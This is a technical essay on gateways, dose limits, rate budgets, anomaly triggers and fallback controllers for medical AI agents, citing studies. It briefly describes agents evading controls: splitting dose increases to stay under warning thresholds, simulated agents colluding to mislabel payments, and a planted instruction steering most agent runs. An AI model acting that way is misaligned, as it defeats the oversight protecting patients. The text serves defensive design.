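*A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (Gerlach and Fischer, 2026) describes a prototype gateway between simulated hospital devices and AI agents. The gateway checks whether a request has the right form, names a permitted device, asks for a value in the allowed range, relies on recent data and complies with the policy. In one example, it accepts a request to set a ventilator's oxygen to 45%, because the allowed range is 21% to 100%. Room air is 21% oxygen, so this range excludes almost nothing a ventilator could deliver. A useful range has to be narrower, and often specific to the patient. The prototype never carries out an operation on a device, so it demonstrates the checks but does not test their effect on care.

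**Permitted drugs and actions.** The gateway should have a list of what the agent may do, as Utah's renewal pilot does for drugs. A new drug or a tool added in an update then stays blocked until someone approves it, whereas a list of forbidden items would let through anything left off by mistake. Entries can include conditions, such as requiring a potassium result from the past three months for spironolactone.

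Some conditions are hard to turn into software checks. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) turns a synthetic policy of 56 rules for a clinical-record agent into code, but keeps only the rules that software can decide from the request and earlier events, such as whether a request is for more than 50 records. It leaves out rules that require understanding language or judging content. "Raise the dose only if the patient is tolerating the drug" would be left out too, and the hospital would have to find a measurable substitute or leave the decision to a pharmacist.

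**Single and cumulative dose.** A limit on each dose does not prevent a dangerous total. At its hard limit of 8 units an hour, the infusion agent could give 192 units of insulin in a day. Its action budget of 80 units per 24 hours stops the agent after ten hours at that rate. The 24 hours must be a rolling period, because if the count restarted at midnight, the agent could give 80 units by midnight and another 80 by ten in the morning. When the agent reaches its budget, the pump must keep running, for the reasons given earlier, so it switches to the physician's preset rate and an alarm alerts a nurse.

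The gateway should add up prescribed doses by ingredient. A patient who takes 3 grams of acetaminophen a day and is then prescribed a combination painkiller containing another 2 grams a day exceeds the usual maximum of 4 grams, although each prescription is acceptable by itself. The gateway should also count the tablets a patient already has. Two 90-day supplies issued a month apart leave five months of tablets in the house, which is a hazard if the drug is dangerous in overdose.

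**Change per step.** A limit on each change controls speed only when there is also a minimum time between changes. Four increases of 25% multiply a dose by 2.4. If the renewal agent can make only one change per patient in 30 days, these increases take at least three months, and a blood test or a visit may reveal the problem before then. The infusion agent triggers a warning only for a single change of more than 1 unit an hour, but it can make a change every five minutes, so it can go from 1 to 8 units an hour in half an hour without a warning. A second limit, on the total increase in any hour, would prevent this.

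Decreases need different treatment, because falling glucose calls for an immediate cut in insulin. The safety rules in Bally and colleagues' system cap the insulin rate, but suspend delivery when the sensor reads 4.3 mmol/L (77 mg/dL) or less, or when glucose is falling rapidly.

The designer must also choose what happens to a request above the limit. Suppose the limit is 8 units an hour, the pump is running at 4, and the agent asks for 9. Refusing the request leaves the patient at 4, while reducing it to the maximum gives 8, which is probably closer to what the patient needs. But a request for 80 units an hour suggests a misplaced decimal point or a misread chart, so the gateway should refuse it and call someone.

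### Limits on many actions

The usual way to limit a rate comes from computer networks. In a *token bucket*, the gateway keeps a store of at most b tokens. Each action uses one token, and new tokens arrive at a rate of r an hour until the store is full. An action that finds no token has to wait or go to a person. At the start of any period there are at most b tokens, and at most rt more arrive in t hours, so

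maximum actions in time t = b + rt

Suppose someone adds a new guideline to the renewal agent's instructions, and the agent starts making 2,000 dose changes an hour. One change in 20 is wrong, and staff notice after two hours. Without a limit, the agent has made 4,000 changes by then, about 200 of them wrong. With b = 20 and r = 30 an hour, the gateway passes at most 20 + 30 × 2 = 80 changes in that time, about 4 of them wrong. Even if every change were wrong, the fault could affect at most 80 patients.

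The protection depends heavily on how soon someone notices the errors. Over two weeks, the same bucket would allow 10,100 changes, about 505 of them wrong. The renewal agent's separate cap of 100 dose changes a day would reduce this to 1,400 changes and about 70 errors, still a serious incident.

A bucket also has to let normal work through. Two thousand unchanged renewals a day average 83 an hour, so 30 tokens an hour would block most of them. With b = 200 and r = 120, the renewals could proceed, but a two-hour fault at the same error rate could then produce 22 wrong ones. Rate limits therefore give the most protection for actions that are normally rare, and each risky type of action needs its own bucket. This also stops a surge in dose changes from using up the tokens needed to renew prescriptions for patients who are about to run out of tablets.

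The gateway should hold blocked actions for review, or discard them and tell the agent it has done so. If it queued them to run later, in the guideline example 3,920 changes would be waiting when staff noticed the fault, and at 30 an hour the gateway would still be issuing them five days later.

**Patients affected.** Eighty dose changes could mean one change for each of 80 patients or many changes for a few, so the hospital needs to cap both the number of changes per patient and the number of patients affected. It can also require a review when several patients receive the same change. For example, once ten patients have had the same adjustment to the same drug, the gateway could hold the eleventh until a pharmacist has reviewed the first ten.

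These counts have to cover all copies of the agent together. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, for an organization willing to risk $250,000 in total. When a price alert gave all of them a reason to buy at once, every order was within its own limit, but the total exposure averaged 2.4 times what the organization would accept. With a thousand agents, it reached 48 times that amount. In the paper's analysis of records of real agents on public benchmarks, a single instruction planted in shared material led to the same outside action in 84% of runs on average. A drug-shortage notice in a hospital's record system could similarly lead every copy of the renewal agent to take the same action.

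If the renewal agent sends a prescription and the record system accepts it but the confirmation gets lost, the agent may try again and leave the patient with two prescriptions. To prevent this, the gateway gives each order an identifier and, when the same order returns, replies with the first result instead of issuing it again. The identifier should be derived from the patient, drug, dose and original request, because a language model may word its second attempt differently. Some repeats are legitimate, for example when a patient has lost the tablets, so a repeat outside the expected interval should go to a person.

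A command is also safer if it states the new rate rather than the change. If "increase the rate by 1 unit an hour" arrives twice, the rate rises twice, but repeating "set the rate to 3 units an hour" has no further effect.

### Weighting actions by clinical impact

A simple count treats the renewal of a cholesterol tablet like an increase in a blood thinner. An action budget can instead charge points for each action and stop the agent when the points run out. One possible charge is

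weight = severity if the action is wrong × chance that staff cannot undo it in time

The formula leaves out the probability that the agent is wrong, because the budget exists for the day when that probability is much higher than anyone thought. Here is an invented example for the renewal agent's 2,000 daily requests:

| Action | Severity if wrong | Chance staff cannot undo it in time | Weight | Usual number a day | Points a day |
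|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew a low-risk drug unchanged | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Renew spironolactone unchanged | 25 | 0.4 | 10 | 60 | 600 |
| Raise the dose of a blood thinner | 50 | 0.3 | 15 | 40 | 600 |

A normal day uses 3,100 points. A budget of 4,000 leaves 900 spare, enough for at most 60 extra increases in a blood thinner.

Severity scores can come from the hazard analysis, with pharmacists and physicians comparing pairs of errors to check the ranking. The hospital can estimate the second factor from how often staff have cancelled wrong prescriptions before the patient took anything. Mohammadi recommends using a cautious figure rather than an average. In the purchasing simulation, 25% of an order's value was lost on average, but each order was counted against the limit at 52% of its value, because losses were below that level in 95% of cases. The gateway has to assign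 the weights itself and give any action it cannot classify the highest weight that might apply. When colluding agents in the simulation could label final payments as refundable, losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs.

Even weights set honestly can be too low when many errors occur together. The estimated chance of undoing an error assumes that staff have time to pursue it. They can telephone one patient about a wrong dose, but perhaps not 60 on the same afternoon. Mohammadi modeled this problem by cutting the recoverable share of each purchase from 75% to 25% during a burst. Losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, although the account still showed spending within budget.

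Weights that are too low also fail differently from weights that are too high. At half the correct charge, the simulated budget allowed excessive losses in 32% of runs, with no warning. At four times the correct charge, only 5% of the proposed spending went ahead, which any manager would notice. Mohammadi concludes that charges should err on the high side. This advice applies only partly to medicine, where blocking a purchase may mean blocking a treatment. The budget charges nothing when the agent declines a valid request, so an agent that refused everyone would appear perfectly safe.

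A shared points limit also lets the agent replace many harmless actions with fewer dangerous ones. On a Sunday with only 500 low-risk renewals and everything else unchanged, 2,300 points would be left over, enough for 153 extra increases in a blood thinner. The simple cap of 100 dose changes a day would still apply, which is a good reason to keep it. The agent could also get around the weights by splitting a large dose change into smaller ones. Two successive increases of 22.5% raise a dose by half, but each stays below the 25% warning threshold, so the gateway should assign points based on the total change over a month.

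Mohammadi tested these charges only on simulated purchases. Hospitals have far more experience with simple dose limits.

### Hard and soft limits in infusion pumps

Smart infusion pumps compare each programmed rate with limits in the hospital's drug library. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026), by Souza, Mourad and colleagues at Baxter, a maker of infusion pumps, covers 13.7 million infusions recorded at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The pumps issued about one alert for every three infusions that used the library. Clinicians overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts and 97.8% of alerts about a large single change in rate.

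Hard limits produced about 7% of the alerts but 68% of the recorded corrections. The second figure is high partly because the researchers counted every hard-limit alert as a correction. Their data do not show how many of the original settings would have injured anyone.

*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 370,000 infusion starts in one neonatal intensive care unit. Hard limits stopped 160 attempts to exceed the maximum dose, some by a factor of 29. The researchers reviewed 20 of these attempts and judged 15 to be true discrepancies. In the other five, nurses may have been running the pump fast to fill the tubing. Nurses overrode 79% of alerts at the soft maximum. In one month, a single patient accounted for three-quarters of all alerts.

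Limits like these catch gross errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, but miss most others. For example, a rate of 4 units an hour can be twice what the patient needs and still be well inside the limits. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* describes a hospital survey that found 37 infusions at the wrong rate and 14 with the wrong drug. The surveyors estimated that stand-alone smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors.

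People can also avoid the limits. In Melton and colleagues' unit, about 13% of infusions ran in a basic mode that bypasses the drug library, partly because the library lacked many of the fluids in use. An agent that can act only through the gateway has no such mode, so hard limits are more reliable for agents than for people. However, the agent also cannot work around a badly chosen limit.

Soft limits probably work worse for agents than for clinicians. As with pumps, clinicians override many drug safety alerts; *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites research in which they overrode 49% to 96% of them. An alert at least makes a busy clinician stop and click. A language model can produce a plausible reason for any order in seconds, so a soft limit that the agent itself can override may do little except create a record. A hospital can make the limit more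 useful by capping overrides separately at a small number, say five a day, and by having a pharmacist read the reasons.

The hospital can test a proposed limit on both correct and incorrect orders before adopting it. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes such a test for a neonatal unit. The researchers studied reported medication errors, then programmed pumps for two imaginary babies, weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg, with correct rates, with rates 2, 5 and 10 times too high, and with the rates of two drugs swapped. For the renewal agent, the hospital could run last year's prescriptions through the gateway. If a proposed limit would have blocked one valid order in 1,000, staff should expect about two wrongly blocked requests a day.

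### When a hard stop delays treatment

Wrongly blocked orders can matter more than their number suggests, as Brian Strom and colleagues found in a randomized trial published in 2010. They studied warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can cause dangerous bleeding by strengthening warfarin's effect. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to one of two groups. When clinicians in the first group ordered one drug for a patient already on the other, or ordered both together, they saw a message that the system could not process the order. In the second group, a pharmacist telephoned clinicians to warn them about the combination, which was the hospitals' usual practice.

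The stop was only "nearly" hard because the clinician could get past it by stating that the antibiotic was for preventing a type of pneumonia that affects people with weak immune systems, or by calling the pharmacist.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the other group. The hard-stop group would have had about 26 desired responses at the other group's rate, so the stop changed the outcome of roughly 85 orders. But it also delayed treatment that four patients needed, two with warfarin and two with the antibiotic. According to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, the delays lasted up to three days. The trial ended early, after six months. Penn Medicine says none of the four patients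 was harmed.

That is about one serious delay for every 21 orders changed. It is hard to tell whether the harm outweighed the benefit, because the main result was a change in prescribing, and nobody knows how many of the 85 orders would have caused a bleed. Strom told HealthExec that the ethics board had worried beforehand that withholding the stop from half the clinicians might be unethical, because its benefit seemed so obvious.

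### Letting a person exceed the limit

The usual response to this problem is to provide a fast way to reach someone who can approve an exception. The Philadelphia trial had this, since each clinician saw the refusal immediately and could call a pharmacist, but four patients still waited. An agent's refused order is easier to miss because no clinician is at the screen when the gateway refuses it. The gateway therefore has to contact a named person itself, give them a deadline to respond, and contact someone else if the deadline passes.

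Whoever answers a request to exceed a limit has to decide and act before the delay harms the patient. When the infusion agent requests more than 8 units of insulin an hour, the pump can continue at 8 while a nurse comes, because high glucose usually does its damage over hours. With a drug that maintains blood pressure, a delay of a few minutes may be too long, so either the limit has to be wide enough for emergencies or bedside staff have to be able to set the pump by hand without the gateway's approval.

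Approval can also be too quick. If it takes one click, the pump data suggest that people will approve nearly everything, and the hard limit will become a soft one. It may be safer for the clinician to write a new order in their own name than to approve the agent's. This takes longer, but the clinician has to enter a dose instead of accepting one. Gerlach and Fischer's prototype has sensible rules for hospitals that do use approvals. Each approval applies to one exact request, the gateway repeats its checks at the moment of approval, and nobody can approve a request after the patient data behind it have changed or gone out of date.

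Reviewers can also run out of time. A pharmacist who spends five minutes on each request can review 20 wrongly blocked requests a day in less than two hours. The 3,920 dose changes blocked in the guideline example would take 327 hours, and a pharmacist facing that queue would either approve requests in bulk or leave urgent ones unread. The gateway should group similar requests so that one decision can reject them all. Exceptions also need a limit. Mohammadi's simulated purchasing system allowed 50 exceptions per period and recorded them in a separate account, leaving the ordinary budget unchanged. This allowance let 93% of the work after a burst go ahead.

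These limits are hardest to get right for nights and weekends. Suppose a patient with two days of tablets left asks for a renewal on Friday evening, the gateway refuses it, and the pharmacist does not return until Monday. For most drugs, a rule that always permits a one-week supply solves the problem. But another week of spironolactone may be dangerous for a patient with no recent potassium result, so that request has to reach an on-call clinician before the tablets run out on Sunday evening.

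## Detecting when the agent should stop

A limit works the same way whether or not anything is wrong. If a patient's sensor shows 8 mmol/L when the true glucose is 5, the infusion agent can give 4 units an hour without exceeding its limit of 8 units an hour or its daily budget. To catch this, the hospital needs a trigger that starts a fallback. Like limits, triggers belong in the gateway or the pump.

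### Missing, stale and implausible data

A missing reading is the easiest fault to detect. The infusion agent starts a fallback after 15 minutes without a valid glucose reading, which is three missed readings in a row, so a single lost signal does not trigger one. If glucose is falling by 0.05 mmol/L a minute, it drops another 0.75 mmol/L during that wait. The home insulin system that Bally and colleagues describe allows longer, returning to the patient's preprogrammed insulin rate within 30 minutes of losing the sensor.

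Stale data are harder to detect because a value is present. A potassium result that reached the record this morning may come from blood drawn last week, so the trigger should use the collection time rather than the filing time.

The gateway can detect implausible data by checking whether a value is possible, whether it has changed faster than is physiologically possible, and whether it has stopped changing. A potassium of 52 is probably 5.2 with a missing decimal point. A glucose that jumps from 6 to 14 mmol/L in five minutes probably reflects a sensor fault. Six identical readings in a row are suspicious because a working sensor's signal nearly always varies a little.

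A sensor that drifts slowly passes all of these checks. *Intelligent and Energy-Autonomous Wearable and Implantable Biosensors* (Bellucci, 2026) describes how a small crack in an implant's coating can cause corrosion, which shifts the electrical signal until an algorithm misclassifies the shift as a change in the patient. One remedy is a built-in self-test, in which the device sends a known signal through its own electronics and stops interpreting the sensor's readings if the result is wrong. This finds faults in the electronics, but a sensor coated with protein can pass the test and still read too low. Detecting that error requires a second measurement of the same quantity.

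### Sources that conflict

For glucose, the second measurement is a fingerstick blood test. Bally and colleagues told patients in their trial to check the sensor this way before breakfast and the evening meal, and to recalibrate it if it read more than 3.0 mmol/L above the fingerstick. They derived these instructions from simulations of the risk of low and high glucose. The rule covers only readings that are too high, which lead to too much insulin.

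The sensor can be wrong for half a day between checks, which is too long for a ward patient on intravenous insulin. A nurse could do a fingerstick every few hours, and the gateway could compare the result with the sensor reading. If the two disagree, it is safer to base the insulin dose on the lower glucose value until someone finds out which is wrong.

The renewal agent relies on documents that can conflict. Suppose the medication list shows 50 mg of metoprolol twice a day, the pharmacy last dispensed 25 mg tablets, and, according to a discharge letter, the cardiologist stopped the drug. A language model can write a convincing explanation for following any of the three. The gateway should therefore compare the coded fields itself and send any mismatch in drug, dose or stop date to a pharmacist. Because the gateway cannot read the letter reliably, the agent should also be required to report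 any conflict it finds in free text. Agreement between two documents is weak evidence that they are correct if one was copied from the other.

### Patients unlike those in the validation data

An agent may have accurate data about a patient and still not handle the case reliably. The first defense is to limit the agent to the kinds of patients included in its validation. If the developer tested the infusion agent on adults who weighed 50 to 120 kg and were neither pregnant nor on dialysis, the gateway can block it from starting for anyone else.

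Such a list misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. Engineers call a case *out-of-distribution* when it comes from a different population than the data used to build the system. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for medical images, notes that AI models are often highly confident about such cases even when they are entirely wrong. An out-of-distribution score is a number that should rise as a case becomes less familiar. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five common kinds:

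- low confidence in the model's top answer
- an "energy" score, which is high when the model's raw scores give no answer strong support
- distance from the known cases in the model's internal representation
- reconstruction error, which is high when a second model, trained to compress and rebuild ordinary cases, rebuilds this one badly
- disagreement among several models trained separately

Distance is the easiest to work by hand. Let z₁ be a patient's weight and z₂ the patient's insulin requirement, each measured in standard deviations from the average, and let r be the correlation between them. The distance D from the average patient is given by

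D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose heavier patients usually need more insulin, with a correlation of 0.7. A patient 1.5 standard deviations above average in both weight and insulin has a distance of 1.6. A patient 1.5 standard deviations below average in weight and 1.5 above in insulin has a distance of 3.9, although neither value is unusual by itself. The hospital might set the trigger at the distance that 1% of validation patients exceed, and accept that about 1% of ordinary patients will trip it.

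These scores work best when the difference is obvious. According to *A Comparative Study*, telling retinal photographs from other pictures may be relatively easy. But a patient with undiagnosed adrenal failure, who is unusually sensitive to insulin, may look ordinary in every field the score uses, and no score or rule can respond to data the system does not receive.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

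*Conformal prediction* turns the model's single answer into a set of possible answers, built to contain the correct one at a chosen rate. A large set means that the prediction is uncertain.

Suppose the renewal agent must choose between "renew", "change the dose" and "refer", and gives each a probability. A pharmacist decides the right answer for 499 past requests. The hospital scores each request as 1 minus the probability that the agent gave to the right answer, then finds the 450th smallest score, say 0.70. The set for a new request includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.30, which is 1 minus 0.70. If the agent gives "renew" 0.62, "refer" 0.35 and "change the dose" 0.03, the set contains both "renew" and "refer", so the request goes to a pharmacist.

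The guarantee comes from counting. If the new request comes from the same population as the 499, its score is equally likely to take any of the 500 places in the sorted list. The chance that it falls in the first 450 places is 90%. In general,

P(correct answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate the hospital has chosen, here 0.10. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will produce large sets. The condition is *exchangeability*, meaning that the new case and the calibration cases could be shuffled without anyone being able to tell. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that violations are "all too common".

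Even when the condition holds, the 90% is an average across all patients. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give the example of a skin classifier with 92% coverage for white patients and 62% for Black patients. Overall coverage still exceeds 90% because Black patients make up only 5% of the total. In their tests on skin images, the prediction sets included the correct diagnosis more often than promised for harmless moles and less often for melanoma.

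They also warn against letting the software act alone whenever the set contains one answer. The guarantee applies to all requests together, so single-answer sets can be wrong more often. Suppose the guarantee permits 10% of sets to miss the right answer, and 20% of requests produce larger sets that all contain it. The permitted misses then fall among the other 80%, so one single-answer set in eight is wrong. Mehrtens and colleagues instead recommend *selective classification*, which accepts only answers above a confidence threshold chosen to reach a target accuracy. This method also needs calibration cases that resemble the new ones.

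If new patients differ from the calibration patients, more of their scores can fall beyond the cutoff, which lowers coverage. When Mehrtens and colleagues applied a tumor detector to images from two hospitals that had not supplied its training data, coverage fell below the target. It also fell when they changed only the proportion of tumor images. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored coverage.

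Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, measured a much larger drop. Five models for detecting chronic kidney disease, built on patients from a hospital in India, had coverage of 80% to 98% on similar patients. On 97 patients from a Boston hospital, coverage was 21% to 25%, against a target of 90%. The test was deliberately harsh, because the disease was far less common in Boston and seven of the 24 inputs were missing and were filled in with typical values. But missing fields do occur in hospitals. The prediction sets also gave little warning of the errors. One model's sets contained only one diagnosis for each Boston patient, and that diagnosis was right for 24% of them.

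Tests that detect a change in the data may not predict how far coverage will fall. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight classification tasks on supply-chain data during the first months of COVID-19. Standard tests detected a change in the data for all eight. Coverage fell by less than 1% in some and more than 70% in others, and the test results barely correlated with the size of the drop. Measuring coverage regularly is more dependable. If a pharmacist labels 200 random requests a month, about 180 of the sets should contain the right answer. A count of 167 or lower would be very unlikely by chance, and the hospital should then stop relying on the sets until it has recalibrated.

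### How far to trust the agent's stated confidence

The simplest trigger would be to ask the agent how confident it is. This works only if its confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 medical exam questions each and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to nearly 13 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy but ranked fifth for calibration. The gap also varied between specialties, from 4 points for skin disease to 14 for social and preventive medicine, so a single confidence threshold would not be equally reliable across a hospital.

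Those models date from 2025 or earlier. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert et al., 2026) tested 13 newer systems in October 2026. Each picks from a fixed list of options and returns a probability for every option, which is close to what a trigger needs. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, the error rate ranged from 1.7% to 12.8% across systems. Two systems gave such answers an average probability of about 0.98, but one was right 98% of the time and the other 89%. Some systems also returned different probabilities when the same question was repeated. A hospital with a threshold of 0.90 could therefore accept an order at 0.91 in one run and send the same order for review at 0.89 in the next.

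Exam questions have a right answer, but a patient's record may not contain enough information to decide. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) removed the correct option from 500 medical questions and replaced it with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose the new option only 19% of the time, and GPT-4o, the best model, chose it 38% of the time. GPT-5's average confidence did fall from 0.81 to 0.69, so a confidence threshold would have stopped many of its wrong answers. Llama 3, a smaller model, answered wrongly with high confidence 83% of the time. Warning the models that details might be missing hardly changed their confidence. The test removed answers rather than patient data, so it may not predict how an agent behaves when, for example, a potassium result is missing.

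On some tasks, a model's stated confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) reports 0.4975 for a model that classified images of bowel tissue. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) found that the confidence of two small models did not meaningfully separate right from wrong answers on questions that required several steps of clinical reasoning. It describes open-ended tasks, where an answer can be partly right, as harder still, and most of the renewal agent's work is open-ended.

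The probabilities that a model assigns to its own words predict whether its answer is correct somewhat better than its stated confidence does. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) found this for every model tested, though the difference for GPT-4o was tiny. Companies that run models over the internet often withhold these probabilities, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not obtain them for GPT-5.

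Low confidence is therefore a reasonable ground for sending a request to a person. High confidence should never cancel another trigger.

### A patient who does not respond as predicted

After the infusion agent changes a rate, it can predict the next glucose reading, and the gateway can compare that prediction with the actual reading. A large gap can trigger a stop without identifying the cause, which may be a loose insulin line, an infection, or a steroid that someone has given but not yet charted.

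A single large gap may be noise. Factories have long used a running total, called a *cumulative sum*, to separate noise from a persistent error. After each reading the gateway calculates

new total = old total + (measured − predicted) − allowance

and resets the total to zero if it goes negative. Suppose the allowance is 0.3 mmol/L and the agent trips when the total reaches 2.0. One reading that is 1.5 too high raises the total to 1.2, and if the next few readings match the prediction, it drains away within 20 minutes. If every reading is 0.8 too high, the total grows by 0.5 each time and reaches 2.0 after four readings, also 20 minutes. A second total, with the sign reversed, detects glucose that is lower than predicted, and should have a lower trip level because low glucose does harm sooner.

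The prediction has to suit the patient. Gholami and colleagues criticize closed-loop systems tuned on the assumption that everyone resembles an "average patient". With such a model, an insulin-resistant patient would repeatedly trigger a stop. An adaptive controller continuously updates its estimate of each patient's response, but adaptation can hide a fault. If the sensor slowly loses sensitivity, the model may adapt to the low readings, and the gap between predicted and measured values disappears. Bellucci argues that calibration software should detect such a loss and not silently correct for it. For the infusion agent, this means limiting how far the model can adapt before a nurse checks the sensor and the line.

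The renewal agent gets feedback over weeks. If it raises the dose of a blood-pressure drug and the patient's pressure has not fallen a month later, the patient may not be taking the tablets. A second increase could then be dangerous if they start. The trigger for stopping is therefore a request for a second increase after no response to the first.

### Abnormal behavior of the agent

Some faults appear in the agent's actions before they affect any patient. The most obvious is a loop, in which the agent repeats a request that keeps failing. The gateway can stop a task after three identical tool calls, or after 30 calls of any kind if normal renewals take fewer than ten. The 30-call limit also catches loops in which the agent rewords the request each time. Other useful measures are the share of requests that end in a dose increase, the number of blocked calls per hour, and attempts to use tools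 that the task does not require.

Repeated reversals by clinicians are a stronger signal because they reflect knowledge of the patient. Suppose pharmacists review 100 of the renewal agent's orders a day and normally reverse 2%. Eight or more reversals in one day would happen by chance about once in 1,000 days, so eight is a reasonable trigger. The gateway should also count reversals separately for each drug, since five reversals of spironolactone matter more than five spread across unrelated drugs.

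This trigger fails if reviewers approve orders without reading them. To test for this, the hospital can add a few deliberately wrong orders to the review queue, block them from reaching any pharmacy, and track how many the reviewers catch.

### Switching to a simpler controller in time

A trigger must detect danger early enough for the fallback to work. Aircraft and robotics engineers address this with *runtime assurance*, which monitors a system during operation and intervenes before it becomes unsafe. The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes its three parts. An advanced controller performs well but hasn't been proved safe. A baseline controller is simple enough to verify. A decision module, also verified, switches control from the advanced controller to the baseline controller.

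The decision module switches to the baseline controller when the advanced controller's next command would take the system out of the *recoverable region*, the set of conditions from which the baseline controller can still prevent harm. Phan and colleagues illustrate this with a small rover whose baseline controller simply brakes. At speed v and maximum braking a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is 0.2 meters at 0.8 meters per second with braking of 1.6 meters per second squared. The module must switch while the nearest obstacle is still farther away than that distance plus a margin.

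For insulin, the equivalent of braking is to stop the pump, and the equivalent of braking distance is how far glucose falls afterwards:

switching threshold = floor + rate of fall × total delay

Take a floor of 4.0 mmol/L and a fall of 0.05 mmol/L a minute. Assume a total delay of 25 minutes, made up of 10 minutes before the sensor shows a change and the next reading arrives, and 15 minutes before the insulin already given wears off. Then

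4.0 + 0.05 × 25 = 5.25 mmol/L (about 95 mg/dL)

If the gateway waited until the sensor showed 4.0, the patient's glucose would reach 2.75 before the fall stopped.

The threshold depends on every number in the calculation. If glucose falls twice as fast, the threshold rises to 6.5. A steady glucose of 5.0 needs no intervention, so a good monitor recalculates the threshold from the current trend, though a trend estimated from two or three noisy readings can be wrong. Sensor error adds directly to the threshold, so a sensor that may read 0.5 too high raises it to 5.75. The 3.0 mmol/L tolerance from Bally and colleagues' home trial would be far too loose here, because a reading of 5.25 could then mean a true glucose of 2.25.

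Phan and colleagues tested the design on a simulated artificial pancreas with a safe glucose range of 4 to 11 mmol/L. They deliberately undertrained the advanced controller, a neural network, and on its own it reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs. With the Simplex design, the baseline controller, which sets insulin to zero, took over before that point. The proof behind the design assumes that the simulated patient matches the real one and that the controller has access to the patient's full condition, which no glucose sensor provides.

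A patient with type 1 diabetes cannot go long without insulin, so the infusion agent's baseline controller also needs a time limit. When the limit is reached, a nurse measures glucose, and the infusion can switch to the physician's preset rate.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that the baseline controller need not be verified in advance if the system checks its plan during operation. They used this method to prove that simulated groups of F-16 aircraft would not collide even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands. For the infusion agent, the gateway would simulate each proposed rate for five minutes followed by zero insulin, and accept the rate only if glucose stayed above 4.0 mmol/L throughout. This avoids having to prove the baseline controller safe in advance, but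 it depends just as much on an accurate patient model.

### Tasks with no verified fallback

Simplex needs a measurable condition, a model of how it changes, and an agreed definition of harm. Clinical reasoning from free text has none of these. When a patient writes "I've felt odd since Tuesday," nobody can calculate how close the situation is to harm or prove that a simple program would respond safely. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues acknowledge in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) that many open-ended tasks are difficult even to specify.

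The renewal agent's safe mode, a short supply of an unchanged prescription, is simple but not verified. If the prescription is making the patient ill, the safe mode continues the harm. For such tasks, the fallback has to be a person. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), which tested nine models on 2,005 cancer-care decisions, calls for systems that detect when a model has reached the limit of its competence and pass the decision to a clinician. It also found that in 3% to 9% of cases, the model stated the correct next step in its reasoning and then gave a different final answer. A gateway could look for that mismatch as a sign that the model has reached its limit, although comparing the two texts would itself take a language model.

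Zheng and colleagues caution that test results used to choose a trigger's threshold are evidence only about the cases tested, and that enforcing the threshold with a verified switch does not guarantee that it is right.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and 0.5% of them, or five, are unsafe. A trigger catches 90% of unsafe actions and wrongly trips on 2% of safe ones. Each day it produces

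- 5 × 0.90 = 4.5 real trips
- 995 × 0.02 = 19.9 false trips

Of about 24 trips, fewer than one in five is real. The trigger is fairly accurate, but safe actions outnumber unsafe ones by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate among them dominates. Here is how the result changes:

| Situation | Unsafe actions caught a day | False trips a day | Share of trips that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 4.5 | 19.9 | 18% |
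| False-positive rate cut to 0.5% | 4.5 | 5.0 | 47% |
| Any one of five such triggers can trip | 5.0 | 95.6 | 5% |
| Two such triggers must both trip | 4.1 | 0.4 | 91% |
| A fault makes 5% of actions unsafe | 45 | 19 | 70% |

The third and fourth rows assume that the triggers err independently, which is optimistic when they use the same data. The third row shows how adding triggers one at a time, each for a good reason, can make a system unusable. The last row shows that most trips are real when the agent breaks, so a sudden rise in the number of trips is itself a useful trigger.

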